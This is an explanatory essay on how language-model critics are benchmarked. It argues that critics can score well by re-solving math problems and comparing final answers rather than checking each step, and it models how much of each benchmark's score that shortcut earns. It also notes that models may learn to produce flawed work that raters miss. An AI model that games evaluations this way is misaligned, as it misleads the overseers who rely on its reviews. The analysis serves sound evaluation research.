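# Critics that re-solve the problem instead of checking the reasoning

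## How can a critic score well without checking the reasoning?

A critic is a language model that assesses whether a worked solution to a problem is wrong, and if so, where and why. Researchers compare critics on critique benchmarks, which are test sets of worked solutions with trusted labels. Many of these benchmarks use mathematics problems with a known final answer, so a critic can judge a solution by re-solving the problem. It produces or recalls the answer itself and compares it with the solution's final answer, without examining any of the steps. Step checking instead tests whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. The two methods often lead to the same judgement, so a benchmark that records only whether the critic judged the solution right or wrong cannot distinguish them.

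Critics are of interest because language models are hard to supervise. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their output, and a rater who misses a mistake may reward it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) cites the difficulty of finding every bug in a large codebase or every factual error in a long essay. If raters keep missing the same kind of error, a model may learn to produce work that looks good but contains that error.

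Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt at a remedy in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained language models to write critiques of summaries, then showed human labelers eight of these critiques beside each summary. Labelers with this help found about 50% more flaws than labelers without it. Some of the summaries came from people who had planted a subtle flaw, which labelers caught 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The assisted labelers' critiques were also about as accurate, since the people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of them valid, against 73% for the unassisted labelers. The main weakness, as OpenAI concedes, is that a person can evaluate such a summary in about ten minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about work that people struggle to judge.

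These critiques helped because a labeler could check them. In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that it was set in a video game. Anyone with the passage can confirm this. A critique containing only the claim that the summary was wrong would have given the labeler nothing to look up.

Saunders and colleagues also used some toy tasks, in which the link between criticising and solving varies a good deal. In one, a model answers multiple-choice questions about a text, and a critique has the form "Answer to question 2 should be A", so a correct critique gives the right answer. In another, a model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical clauses, and a critique names a clause that the proposed values fail to satisfy. A critic can find such a clause by substituting the proposed values, without knowing a correct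 set.

### Why the benchmarks use problems with known answers

Much of the material comes from two collections of math problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one, and each answer is a single number.

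*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduces MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems across seven subjects and five difficulty levels. Each problem has a full worked solution and one boxed final answer, which a program can compare with a model's answer after standardizing the notation.

Labelling solutions by their final answers appeals to people who build critique benchmarks because it takes almost no work. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) narrowed 780,000 model-written responses to mathematics, coding and general-knowledge questions down to about 3,000, which a program labelled. For the GSM8K problems, the program checked whether the final number in the response equalled the known answer, so nobody had to read the working.

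Checking the reasoning takes far more work. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two Olympiad-level sets, and recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics to find the first mistake in each. Three annotators read every solution, and a fourth and fifth joined when they disagreed, but the team still discarded about 30% of the solutions because the annotators couldn't agree. The annotators didn't have to solve the problems, but they hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach, so the team gave them a trusted worked solution to each problem. Even experts were slow and unreliable at checking steps when they didn't know where the steps should lead.

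For *MR-GSM8K*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) labelled about 3,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and variations on them. They automatically marked any solution with a wrong final answer as incorrect, and had annotators read the reasoning in the rest, because a solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues had already acknowledged this problem in their own labels. A right-answer, wrong-reasoning item is a solution with a correct final answer but at least one invalid step. Among the solutions with correct final answers that Zheng and colleagues examined, 3.5% for GSM8K and 18.8% for MATH were of this kind.

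### What a critic may have to produce

The least demanding benchmarks score only the critic's verdict, which is its overall judgement that the solution is correct or incorrect. Luo and colleagues have the critic write an analysis first, but they score only the verdict. They treat it as a proxy for the analysis because earlier work found a strong correlation between the accuracy of a model's intermediate reasoning and the accuracy of its final answer. This inference is weak for critics, because a critic that already has the right answer to the problem can give a correct verdict even if its analysis is empty.

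Judging a critic's verdicts requires both its acceptance rate on correct solutions (which papers call the true positive rate) and its rejection rate on wrong solutions (the true negative rate), because either number alone can mislead. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, the small model Llama3-8B, given no worked examples to imitate, rejected 98.3% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 3.2% of the correct ones, because it called nearly every solution wrong.

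A benchmark can instead require the critic to identify the first-error step, the earliest wrong step in a solution. In Zheng and colleagues' format, the critic gives the number of that step, or −1 if it finds no error. If *a* is the share of wrong solutions in which it names the right step and *b* is the share of correct solutions that it passes, the score is the harmonic mean of *a* and *b*, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). A critic that passes every solution has *a* = 0 and scores zero. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still reports results on the same benchmark with this score.

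Some benchmarks also require an explanation of the error. Zeng and colleagues ask the critic for a verdict, the first wrong step and the reason it is wrong, and a human or a model grades the reason only if the critic gets the first two right. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model they tested, rejected 91.8% of the wrong solutions but identified the first wrong step in only 48.8% of them. A critic that mostly re-solved the problems would produce a gap like this, but so would one that checked the steps and suspected an error but could not locate it.

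Critics may also be asked for a corrected solution. *CriticBench* (2024) scores correction as well as critique, and *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes another benchmark, CriticEval, in which models revise a response using feedback. When a problem has one known answer, a critic can produce a corrected solution by ignoring the flawed attempt and solving the problem from scratch.

In tasks other than mathematics, too, a critic can reach the right verdict without writing a good critique. Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model's own verdicts picked the better of two summaries with how well people picked it using the model's written critiques. The verdicts did better, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. The models may have detected flaws that they did not describe in their critiques. But the researchers also raise the possibility that a model could recognise from the writing style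 which labeler had produced an answer, and guess that the answer was flawed because that labeler's work tends to have flaws.

### A worked example: the price of five tickets

Suppose the problem asks for the total price of three adult tickets at $12 each and two child tickets at $7 each. The adult tickets cost $36 and the child tickets $14, so the answer is $50. Here are two faulty solutions.

| Step | Solution A | Solution B |
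|---|---|---|
| 1. Adult tickets | 3 × 12 = 38 | 3 × 12 = 38 |
| 2. Child tickets | 2 × 7 = 14 | 2 × 7 = 12 |
| 3. Total | 38 + 14 = 52 | 38 + 12 = 50 |

Solution A contains one slip, which carries through to the total. Solution B contains two slips that happen to cancel.

A re-solving critic given Solution A gets $50, sees that the solution's answer is $52, and rejects it. The verdict is right, but the critic has not looked at the line with the mistake. A step-checking critic finds that 3 × 12 is 36 and rejects the solution at step 1. If only the verdict is graded, the two critics get the same score. Both would also accept a flawless solution.

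The two critics reach different verdicts on Solution B. The re-solving critic gets $50, sees that the solution's answer is also $50, and accepts it even though two of its three lines are false. The step-checking critic stops at step 1, as before.

A stricter kind of step checking would continue past the first error. *Hard2Verify* (2025) defines a correct step as one that is entirely correct and consistent with the problem and every earlier step, and it counts any step that builds on an error as wrong. By that rule, step 3 of Solution A is incorrect even though 38 and 14 do make 52. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error because it is debatable whether such later steps count as correct.

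The source of the label determines which critic is scored correct on Solution B. The critic that checks the steps is scored correct if the label comes from an annotator who also read them, but a program that compares only final answers will label the solution correct and so favor the critic that ignored the steps. The instructions to the critic can have the same effect. Under the prompt in *Critique to Verify* (2025), the critic writes a numbered, step-by-step analysis and then a closing line that reads "True" if the boxed answer is correct. Solution B's boxed answer is correct, so the right closing line would be "True", whatever the analysis found in steps 1 and 2.

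### Recomputing the answer and recalling it

A re-solving critic can get its $50 in two ways, which depend on different things. Recomputing depends on solving ability, the share of problems whose final answer a model gets right when it works alone. On GSM8K this was already high in 2023, when Luo and colleagues measured 91.3% for GPT-4. A critic that strong could have produced the right number to compare with on about nine problems in ten. The same researchers' instructions tell the critic that it will not have access to the correct reference answer, but they don't stop it from working the answer out itself.

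The written analysis doesn't always show whether the critic checked the reasoning or re-solved the problem. In one example, a student overlooks a buy-one-get-one-free offer and prices razors at 75 cents each. The critic's analysis mentions the offer and gives the right price, 25 cents. We can't tell from this whether the critic noticed the missing offer in the student's working or solved the problem first and then looked for a difference.

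Recall depends on contamination, the presence of benchmark problems, answers or labels in a model's training data. GSM8K and MATH have been public since 2021, so newer models could easily have trained on them. Cobbe and colleagues raised a related concern in the original GSM8K paper. They trained verifiers, models that estimate how likely a solution is to be correct, on 100 sampled solutions to each training problem. With few training problems, the verifiers brought no benefit. The researchers believed these verifiers learned the correct answers faster than they learned what sound reasoning looks like, but did not test this explanation separately.

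Asking a model for a critique gives its verdict little protection against contamination. Zeng and colleagues hoped critique would avoid the problem, since the model has to judge a solution instead of supplying an answer it might have memorised. But a model that remembers "50" for the ticket problem can reject Solution A using only that answer.

Changing the numbers would distinguish the two routes. If the child ticket rises to $8, the correct total becomes $52. A critic that recomputes the answer will get $52, while one that relies on remembering the original problem will reject a correct solution because it doesn't end at $50.

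A critic can also avoid checking the reasoning by relying on coarse cues in the solution, without working out the answer or following the steps. Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier paired with a large solution-writing model did much better than the reverse pairing, and they suspected that verifiers often relied on such cues.

Sometimes the designers of a system want re-solving. In *ODSA* (2026), the verifier receives a proposed final answer without any working. It is told to try to refute the answer and, if that fails, to solve the problem itself as confirmation. This is sensible when the aim is a correct number. A critique benchmark is meant to measure how well a model checks reasoning, but if re-solving earns the marks, the score measures solving ability instead. A developer might use that score to choose a model to help people review work that neither they nor the model could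 have produced. The developer may have picked the best solver, which will have no answer of its own to compare with that work.

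## How much of the score can re-solving earn?

The two critics in the ticket example disagreed only about Solution B, which reached $50 through two mistakes that cancelled out. If most solutions in a benchmark don't have cancelling mistakes, a critic that only re-solves should score nearly as well as one that reads every line. Its score depends on how well it solves problems and on what the benchmark requires. The formulas and scores below are rough estimates from a simple model, not results from a published study.

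### When only the verdict counts

Let *s* be the fraction of problems the re-solving critic solves correctly. It accepts a correct solution whenever its own answer is right, so its acceptance rate on correct solutions is *s*.

If the solution ends in a wrong answer, a critic that gets the right answer rejects it. A critic that gets a wrong answer usually rejects it too, because there are many possible wrong answers and the two seldom match. Let *c* be the chance that the critic's answer matches the solution's when both are wrong. The critic then accepts a wrong solution with probability (1 − *s*)*c* and rejects it with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)*c*.

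The average of the two rates, called balanced accuracy, is 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 + *c*)/2. With *s* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.1, the critic accepts 95% of correct solutions and rejects 99.5% of wrong ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.97. With *s* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.2, it accepts 50% and rejects 90%, which gives 0.70. Even though this second critic fails half the problems, it beats the 0.50 expected from a coin toss because it can reject a wrong solution without having the right answer.

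The model also implies that most of the critic's mistakes should be rejections of correct solutions, which researchers can test. The critic wrongly rejects a share 1 − *s* of the correct solutions, but wrongly accepts only (1 − *s*)*c* of the wrong ones. If the benchmark has equal numbers of each, false rejections make up 1/(1 + *c*) of all mistakes, whatever the value of *s*. That is 91% at *c* = 0.1 and 83% at *c* = 0.2. A critic that reads the steps but overlooks errors would instead err by accepting wrong solutions.

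The model is crude because it uses one value of *s* for every problem, although correct solutions tend to come from easier problems, which the critic is also more likely to solve. The value of *c* can also be well above 0.2. On a four-option question, a critic that picks a wrong option at random will match the solution's wrong answer a third of the time. A critic that reads the solution before solving the problem may repeat its mistake. But even if *c* were 1, balanced accuracy would only fall to *s*.

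Luo and colleagues grade only verdicts, on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so the model applies directly to their benchmark. They selected problems and solutions to separate strong critics from weak ones, which also makes re-solving harder. They kept problems on which the model-written solutions were split between the right answer and wrong ones. For GSM8K, the right answer appeared between about 0.35 and 1.4 times as often as the most common wrong answer. They then took the incorrect solution from those ending in that wrong answer.

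In their illustration, 50 of 100 sampled solutions end in the right answer, 40 share one wrong answer and 10 share another, and the incorrect solution comes from the 40. A critic that answers as the writing model does is right half the time, so *s* = 0.5. When it is wrong, it gives the incorrect solution's answer in 40 cases out of 50, so *c* = 0.8 and its balanced accuracy is only 0.55. Choosing the most common wrong answer doesn't protect against much stronger solvers, since a critic with *s* = 0.95 and the same *c* still gets about 0.955.

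A high *c* may also explain why models of every size in Luo and colleagues' study did no better than chance at judging their own answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The researchers suspect that the false belief behind a wrong answer also misleads the model when it judges that answer.

They ignored the written analysis on the grounds that a right verdict usually goes with sound reasoning. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 MATH problems from the 2024 *CriticBench*, which also grades critiques by their verdicts. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the critiques, and graduate students in science and engineering judged them. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but in almost a third of those (26.0% of all cases) the students found the analysis faulty. It either missed the real error in a wrong solution or claimed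 an error in a correct one.

The critiques with wrong verdicts are less informative because the students marked them down only if their analysis contradicted their verdict, so a consistently mistaken critique could count as high quality. The result for right verdicts is enough to undermine the proxy, but it doesn't show how the critic reached those verdicts. Either a re-solver or a confused step checker that happened to be right could write such critiques.

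### When the critic must name the first wrong step

A verdict alone earns less if the critic must also locate the error. Let *l* be the location rate, the share of rejected erroneous solutions in which the critic names the right step. Let *q* be the share of erroneous solutions that still reach the right final answer.

Among the erroneous solutions, a share 1 − *q* end in a wrong answer, and the critic rejects these at the rate 1 − (1 − *s*)*c*, as before. The rest are right-answer, wrong-reasoning items. The re-solver rejects one of these only if its own answer is wrong, which happens at the rate 1 − *s*. Its accuracy on erroneous solutions is therefore

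*l*[(1 − *q*)(1 − (1 − *s*)*c*) + *q*(1 − *s*)]

and its accuracy on correct solutions is still *s*. ProcessBench's score, the harmonic mean of the two, is known as F1.

The strong solver again has *s* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.1. If no erroneous solution has a right answer and the critic guesses which of six steps contains the error, *l* is 1/6 and F1 is 0.28. If the critic locates the error four times in five, F1 rises to 0.87. At that same rate, F1 falls to 0.58 if half the erroneous solutions end in the right answer.

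Guessing earns little on ProcessBench. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested rules that always name the first, middle or last step without reading anything. On records of software agents at work, the best such rule did two or three times as well as random guessing, because the step labelled as the error often falls in a predictable place. On benchmarks of mathematical solutions, the best rule did only about 1.1 times as well as random guessing.

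A re-solver can compare its own working with the solution's and look for the first step where the numbers differ, instead of guessing where the error is. For example, one ProcessBench problem asks for a whole number *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° from 568° to get 208°, but its third step claims that cos 208° equals cos(−28°). A critic solving the problem by itself would also reach 208°, then use the symmetry of the cosine to get 152°. Its working would first differ from the solution's at the third step, which is the step the annotators marked.

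Zheng and colleagues print a critique of the same solution by QwQ-32B-Preview. It tests the general rule behind the third step, that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), with θ = 30° and finds that the two sides have opposite signs. It never works out *n*, but it names the same step as the other critic. Both critics would get full marks, although only QwQ-32B-Preview has tested the reasoning.

Comparing numbers works best when the critic and the solution use the same method. Otherwise, there may be no matching quantities to compare. The comparison also misses steps that reach a true result without justifying it. If the critic's own working contains a mistake, the first difference may be the critic's error. The formula overstates the score in this case, because it applies the same *l* to rejections that result only from the critic's mistakes.

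*GPRM* (2026) reports that the benchmark PRMBench asks for every wrong step. This might make it less useful for a critic to compare the solution with its own, because after the first error the numbers in the two may all differ, and the critic can't easily tell a new mistake from the effects of the old one. Whether this lowers the critic's score depends on how the annotators label steps that follow correctly from a wrong number.

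### What ProcessBench leaves to a re-solver

The two Olympiad-level problem sets in ProcessBench are OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Some broke their work into fragments and others wrote long paragraphs, so Zheng and colleagues had another model divide every solution into more evenly sized steps.

The team sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, 200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other sources. The annotators counted wrong calculations, faulty deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications as errors. The team dropped the under 1% of solutions that had a wrong final answer but no error the annotators could find. Every remaining solution with a wrong final answer is therefore labelled erroneous, which helps a critic that judges solutions by their final answers.

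The annotators found errors in many of the solutions with right answers, and found more in harder sources. The last column below gives the model's predicted F1 for a re-solver with *s* = 0.95, *c* = 0.1 and *l* = 0.8.

| Source | Erroneous | Correct | Share of right-answer solutions with an error | *q* | Re-solver's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 | 3.5% | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| MATH | 594 | 406 | 18.8% | 0.16 | 0.79 |
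| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 32.2% | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 241 | 51.8% | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The values of *q* are lower than the shares beside them because *q* is a fraction of all erroneous solutions, including every solution with a wrong answer. For Omni-MATH, 259 of the 500 right-answer solutions contained an error. Adding the 500 wrong-answer solutions makes 759 erroneous solutions, so *q* is 259/759, or 0.34.

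The re-solver's predicted scores average 0.77. Of the critics that Zheng and colleagues tested, only OpenAI's o1-mini did better, with 0.879. QwQ-32B-Preview got 0.715 and GPT-4o 0.619. A sufficiently strong solver could therefore beat most of these critics without checking whether any step followed from the last. The comparison doesn't show that the critics themselves were re-solving, since few models of 2024 could have solved close to 95% of the Olympiad-level problems. But an *l* of 0.8 may be optimistic for the hardest problems. On Omni-MATH, the first three annotators agreed immediately on only 47.8% of the erroneous solutions that the team kept, against 80.1% of the correct ones.

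The model also limits a re-solver's accuracy on erroneous solutions to at most 1 − *qs*, even if it always names the right step and never reaches the same wrong answer as the solution. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini passed 91.7% of the correct solutions. A re-solver with that acceptance rate could get at most 68.7% of the erroneous ones right, but o1-mini got 74.8%. On OlympiadBench, the limit is 76.7%, and o1-mini got 80.2%.

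So o1-mini probably did more than compare final answers. That method alone would explain its Omni-MATH result only if it failed to solve over a quarter of the problems behind the right-answer, wrong-reasoning items and still named the right step every time. It might also have compared its intermediate numbers with the solution's, even when the final answers agreed. That is still re-solving, and it would have caught the slips in Solution B. Its scores on GSM8K and MATH are below the ceiling, so it could have reached them by comparing final answers alone.

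ProcessBench is less useful for testing whether a critic's mistakes are mostly false rejections, because it gives credit for an erroneous solution only if the critic also names the right step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that detecting errors in flawed solutions is generally harder than recognising correct ones. That looks like the opposite of the prediction, but the scoring rule makes the comparison uneven. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct accepted every correct GSM8K solution and got credit for 15.5% of the erroneous ones. It may have accepted most of the others, or rejected them and named the wrong step.

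*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same task and the same F1 on 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. It finds that general language models report too many errors compared with process reward models, which are trained to score each step. A re-solver would err in this direction, but so would an overly strict step checker. The finding also compares two kinds of model without showing that either makes more false rejections than false acceptances.

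### When the critic is graded on its correction

Tang and colleagues wanted to grade critiques by the answers they lead to. In their benchmark, RealCritic, the critic goes through a solution step by step, stops at the first error and writes a corrected solution. If it finds no error, it repeats the solution's answer. Its score is the share of cases in which its final answer is right. The benchmark has 2,093 solutions, about half of them correct, to problems from five mathematics sets and three sets of multiple-choice questions.

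The score depends only on the final answer, not on the critic's analysis, its verdict or the step it names. A critic that ignores the solution and writes its own will therefore get full marks on every problem it can solve, so its expected score is its solve rate, *s*. The researchers deliberately took many of the solutions with correct answers from weaker models, whose reasoning is more likely to contain flaws, but a critic that finds such a flaw scores no higher than one that overlooks it and repeats the answer.

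Tang and colleagues acknowledge the shortcut and instruct the critic to keep the original steps up to the error and continue from there. They also designed a check in which a second model looks for critics that solve the problem before criticising the solution, or that avoid fixing the errors they point out. Expert annotators reviewed 100 critiques and found that 98% followed the required format, so the team left the check out of the scoring.

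That is good evidence about how those models behaved under those instructions. But a model that re-solved the problem instead of checking the reasoning would not score any lower, and a developer who trained a critic to raise its score might well end up with one that does this. The check also covers only the written critique, so it would miss a critic that had solved the problem before it began writing.

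The researchers had six models solve the same problems directly, which shows how much the models would have gained as critics by re-solving. Four of them averaged higher by solving than by critiquing other models' solutions. Qwen2.5-72B-Math-Instruct got 67.6% by solving and 58.7% by critiquing, and GPT-4o got 58.6% and 55.1%. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the difference was only 0.2 points.

Mistral-Large and o1-mini did better as critics than when they answered directly, but o1-mini's direct score may understate its ability. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions, o1-mini got 68.1% answering directly, while every other model got at least 86%. It got 87.5% when it reviewed its own answers.

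All six models scored higher as critics than as solvers on the OlympiadBench problems. Real checking could explain this, since a critic can recognise a sound solution that it couldn't have found, but so could repeating the answers shown. About half of the solutions were correct, so a critic that repeated every answer would have scored about 50%, and four of the six scored below that. Tang and colleagues also ran a version with only incorrect solutions, where repeating the answer earns nothing but re-solving would still earn a mark for every problem the critic can solve.

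The direct scores do hint that critics don't always re-solve the problem. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solved 44.2% of RealCritic's OlympiadBench problems. As a critic on ProcessBench, it accepted 92.6% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, far more than it would have if it rejected every answer it couldn't reproduce. The comparison is loose because the two benchmarks use different selections of problems and RealCritic leaves out those that every model solved. But the gap is large, which suggests that this critic tended to accept solutions when it had no answer of its own to compare them with.

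For a critic with *s* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.1, the model gives these scores in each format:

| What the benchmark grades | What the re-solver does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Compares final answers | 0.97 (balanced accuracy) |
| First-error step, *q* = 0 | Guesses among six steps | 0.28 (F1) |
| First-error step, *q* = 0 | Finds where its numbers first differ, *l* = 0.8 | 0.87 (F1) |
| First-error step, *q* = 0.5 | Finds where its numbers first differ, *l* = 0.8 | 0.58 (F1) |
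| Final answer of the correction | Writes its own solution | 0.95 (share right) |

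## Do better solvers make better critics?

If critics re-solve the problems they judge, better solvers should get higher critique scores. Under the simple model of a re-solving critic, a ten-point increase in solving ability *s* raises balanced accuracy by five to ten points, depending on *c*, the chance that the critic reaches the same wrong answer as the solution.

Researchers have studied the link between solving and critiquing in two ways. Some give many models the same problems and test whether the better solvers are also the better critics. Such a link could reflect general strength, since a larger and better-trained model tends to do everything better. Others compare one model's judgements on problems it can solve with its judgements on problems it can't. This holds general strength constant, but the two groups of problems may differ in other ways.

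### Comparing models on the same problems

*CriticBench* covered 17 models and 15 datasets, ranging from mathematics to coding. Most of the models attempted the problems on their own and also judged about 3,800 model-written solutions. Their scores on the two tasks rose together in roughly a straight line. GPT-4 was best at both, solving 74.3% of the problems and scoring 86.0 as a critic.

The critique score makes this line hard to interpret. It is the harmonic mean of the share of rejected solutions that are wrong and the share of wrong solutions that the critic rejects. About 52% of the solutions were wrong, so a critic that rejected everything would score about 68. Only GPT-4 beat that when the prompt included worked examples, the setting the researchers mostly analysed. Differences among the other models' scores may partly reflect how readily they reject solutions. Vicuna-13b, for instance,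 rejected 22% of solutions when the prompt asked for a bare verdict and 4.8% when it asked for an analysis first.

The small model Phi-2 was a clear exception to the trend. It solved 45.2% of the problems, slightly more than Vicuna-33b's 42.3%, but scored only 25.8 as a critic, compared with Vicuna-33b's 51.8. The researchers suggest that Phi-2's training on textbooks and exercises taught it to solve problems but not to judge solutions.

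*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared solving and judging on the same 350 questions. GPT-4o wrote one correct and one incorrect response to each question, and a judge had to pick the correct one. The judge saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and got no credit if it contradicted itself. The table gives the percentage of questions each model solved and the percentage of pairs it judged correctly.

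| Model | All: solved | All: judged | Math: solved | Math: judged | Coding: solved | Coding: judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

The overall scores are close, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. But their prompt instructed the judge to re-solve each problem by writing its own answer before looking for the better response. GPT-4o judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly with this prompt and 50.9% with a simpler one requesting only a preference. With the simpler prompt, its score was nine points lower in mathematics, but it judged one more pair correctly in coding.

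The coding results make sense if judges rely on comparing answers. Two correct programs can look different, so a judge that has written a working program still can't tell at a glance which of two candidate programs works. In mathematics, the judge can compare final answers, and it can do better than it would solving the problem alone because it only has to choose between two candidates.

### How steep is the line?

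*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison, using GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model attempted each of 2,347 mathematics problems 64 times, and the average success rate across all the models measured a problem's difficulty. The models then judged a sample of one another's solutions, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones where possible. The study also used 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions in ordinary language.

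Each solution's label depended only on its final answer, which suits a critic that re-solves the problem. Across all the mathematics problems, solving ability had a strong linear correlation with balanced accuracy. The correlation coefficient was above 0.9 for problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time on average. On hard problems, with success rates of 10% to 30%, critique accuracy rose with solving ability at first, then levelled off near 0.65.

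A correlation coefficient measures how closely the points follow a line. The re-solver model also predicts the line's slope, which the coefficient doesn't measure. Zhou and colleagues give approximate scores for a few critics. The table compares these scores with the lowest and highest balanced accuracy that the model allows for any value of *c*.

| Average success rate on the problems | Critic | Critic's own solving rate | Re-solver's range | Observed |
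|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.40–0.70 | 0.7 |
| 20–30% | Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.7 |
| 40–50% | A weaker model | 0.5 | 0.50–0.75 | 0.7 |
| 40–50% | Qwen3-32B | 0.8 | 0.80–0.90 | 0.75 |

Critics' scores rise less with solving rate than they would if critics were re-solving the problems. On the medium problems, an increase in solving rate from 0.5 to 0.8 should add at least 15 points to a re-solver's score, but it added about five. Qwen3-32B scored even lower on these problems than re-solving would predict, and would have done better by solving each problem alone and comparing answers. On the hard problems, re-solving could explain both scores only if the weaker solver never reached the same wrong answer as the solutions and the stronger one did so half the time.

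Results on the easiest problems are also evidence against the idea that critics only re-solve the problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of these problems, so if they had judged solutions only by re-solving, both should have been nearly perfect critics. But their balanced accuracies differed by about 0.1. Zhou and colleagues attribute such differences to the ability to spot subtle mistakes, which a model can lack even if it solves the problem.

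These figures are rounded, and a model may solve problems less well when shown someone else's solution. Faulty answer keys could also lower scores on hard problems, since a problem with the wrong official answer appears hard for every model. Even so, a correlation above 0.9 is compatible with critics that behave quite unlike re-solvers.

### Signs of re-solving in the critics' mistakes

The critics did sometimes re-solve the problem. In one puzzle, platypuses are toothless mammals, and the question is whether it follows that they are reptiles. The answer key marks this as uncertain. Qwen2.5-72B called the reasoning in a solution with this answer mostly correct, but rejected the solution because its own answer was "No".

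Another case is harder to classify because GPT-4o both produced its own wrong answer and disputed a particular step in a correct solution. Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls in the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The two bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks either of the two balls that now share a color, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. GPT-4o rejected the solution on the grounds that Bob had to return the very ball Alice had given him, and it put the probability at 1/5.

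To find out how common this was, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's analyses of correct solutions and look for mistakes GPT-4o made while working out all or part of its own answer. In the hard set of problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained such a mistake, and the share rose with difficulty.

That percentage probably includes some failed step checks. GPT-4.1-mini was told to count any statement of what is true about the problem as a sign of solving, so even "this line should give 36" would count. A critic that rejects a sound solution has also usually said something false about it. Even where GPT-4o did work out a wrong answer, that answer may not have caused the rejection. The result covers only GPT-4o, so the other 14 critics may have behaved differently.

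The verdicts provide separate evidence. As problems got harder, the critics accepted fewer of the correct solutions, but their rejection rate on wrong solutions showed no clear trend. The re-solver model predicts roughly this when *c* is small. If *c* is 0.1 and *s* falls from 0.9 to 0.3, acceptance of correct solutions falls from 90% to 30%, while rejection of wrong ones falls only from 99% to 93%.

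A step checker could produce the same pattern if it tended to reject steps it couldn't follow. The rejection rates are also a weak test, because raising *c* lets the model fit a trend. For example, Zhou and colleagues found that two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict rejected more of the wrong solutions on easier problems. A re-solver with *c* at 0.5 would do the same.

The results on hard reasoning questions are more distinctive because critics scored below 0.5, while a critic that simply couldn't follow the reasoning should score about 0.5. Zhou and colleagues attribute these low scores to what they call a "solve-and-match" strategy. Some of these questions have only three options, so *c* is 0.5 for a critic that picks a wrong one at random. The re-solver model then gives a balanced accuracy below 0.5 whenever the critic solves fewer than a third of the problems,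 and the models solved these problems less than 30% of the time on average.

The effect didn't appear in the knowledge questions, which have up to ten options. With ten options, a re-solver would fall below chance only if it solved fewer than 10% of the problems. Re-solving fits these results well, although a step checker that shared the solution writer's misconception could also do worse than chance.

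### When a stronger model writes the mistake

Nearly every critic did worse on wrong solutions written by stronger models. To compare writers fairly, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B.

Pure re-solving could hardly produce the 17%. The critic's solving ability is the same whoever wrote the solutions, so only *c* can change. To reject only 17%, Qwen2.5-72B would have to get at least 83% of the problems wrong. If it got exactly 83% wrong, it would have to reach the same wrong answer as Qwen3-32B on all of those problems.

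Shared wrong answers may explain part of the result, since the two models come from the same family and may have learned the same misconceptions. Zhou and colleagues cite concurrent work by Lu and colleagues, who found that verification works particularly well when the critic and the writer come from different families. Tan and colleagues saw something similar when they rebuilt their test with responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude judged 44.8% of the pairs it had written correctly, compared with 64.3% of the pairs written by GPT-4o. But the Claude pairs were also harder for other models, and they came from questions that Claude answered inconsistently.

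But critics outside the Qwen family also missed more of the strong writers' mistakes, possibly because those writers' solutions were coherent. A critic that follows a coherent argument line by line may accept it without noticing a missing case, even if it would have got the right answer by solving the problem itself.

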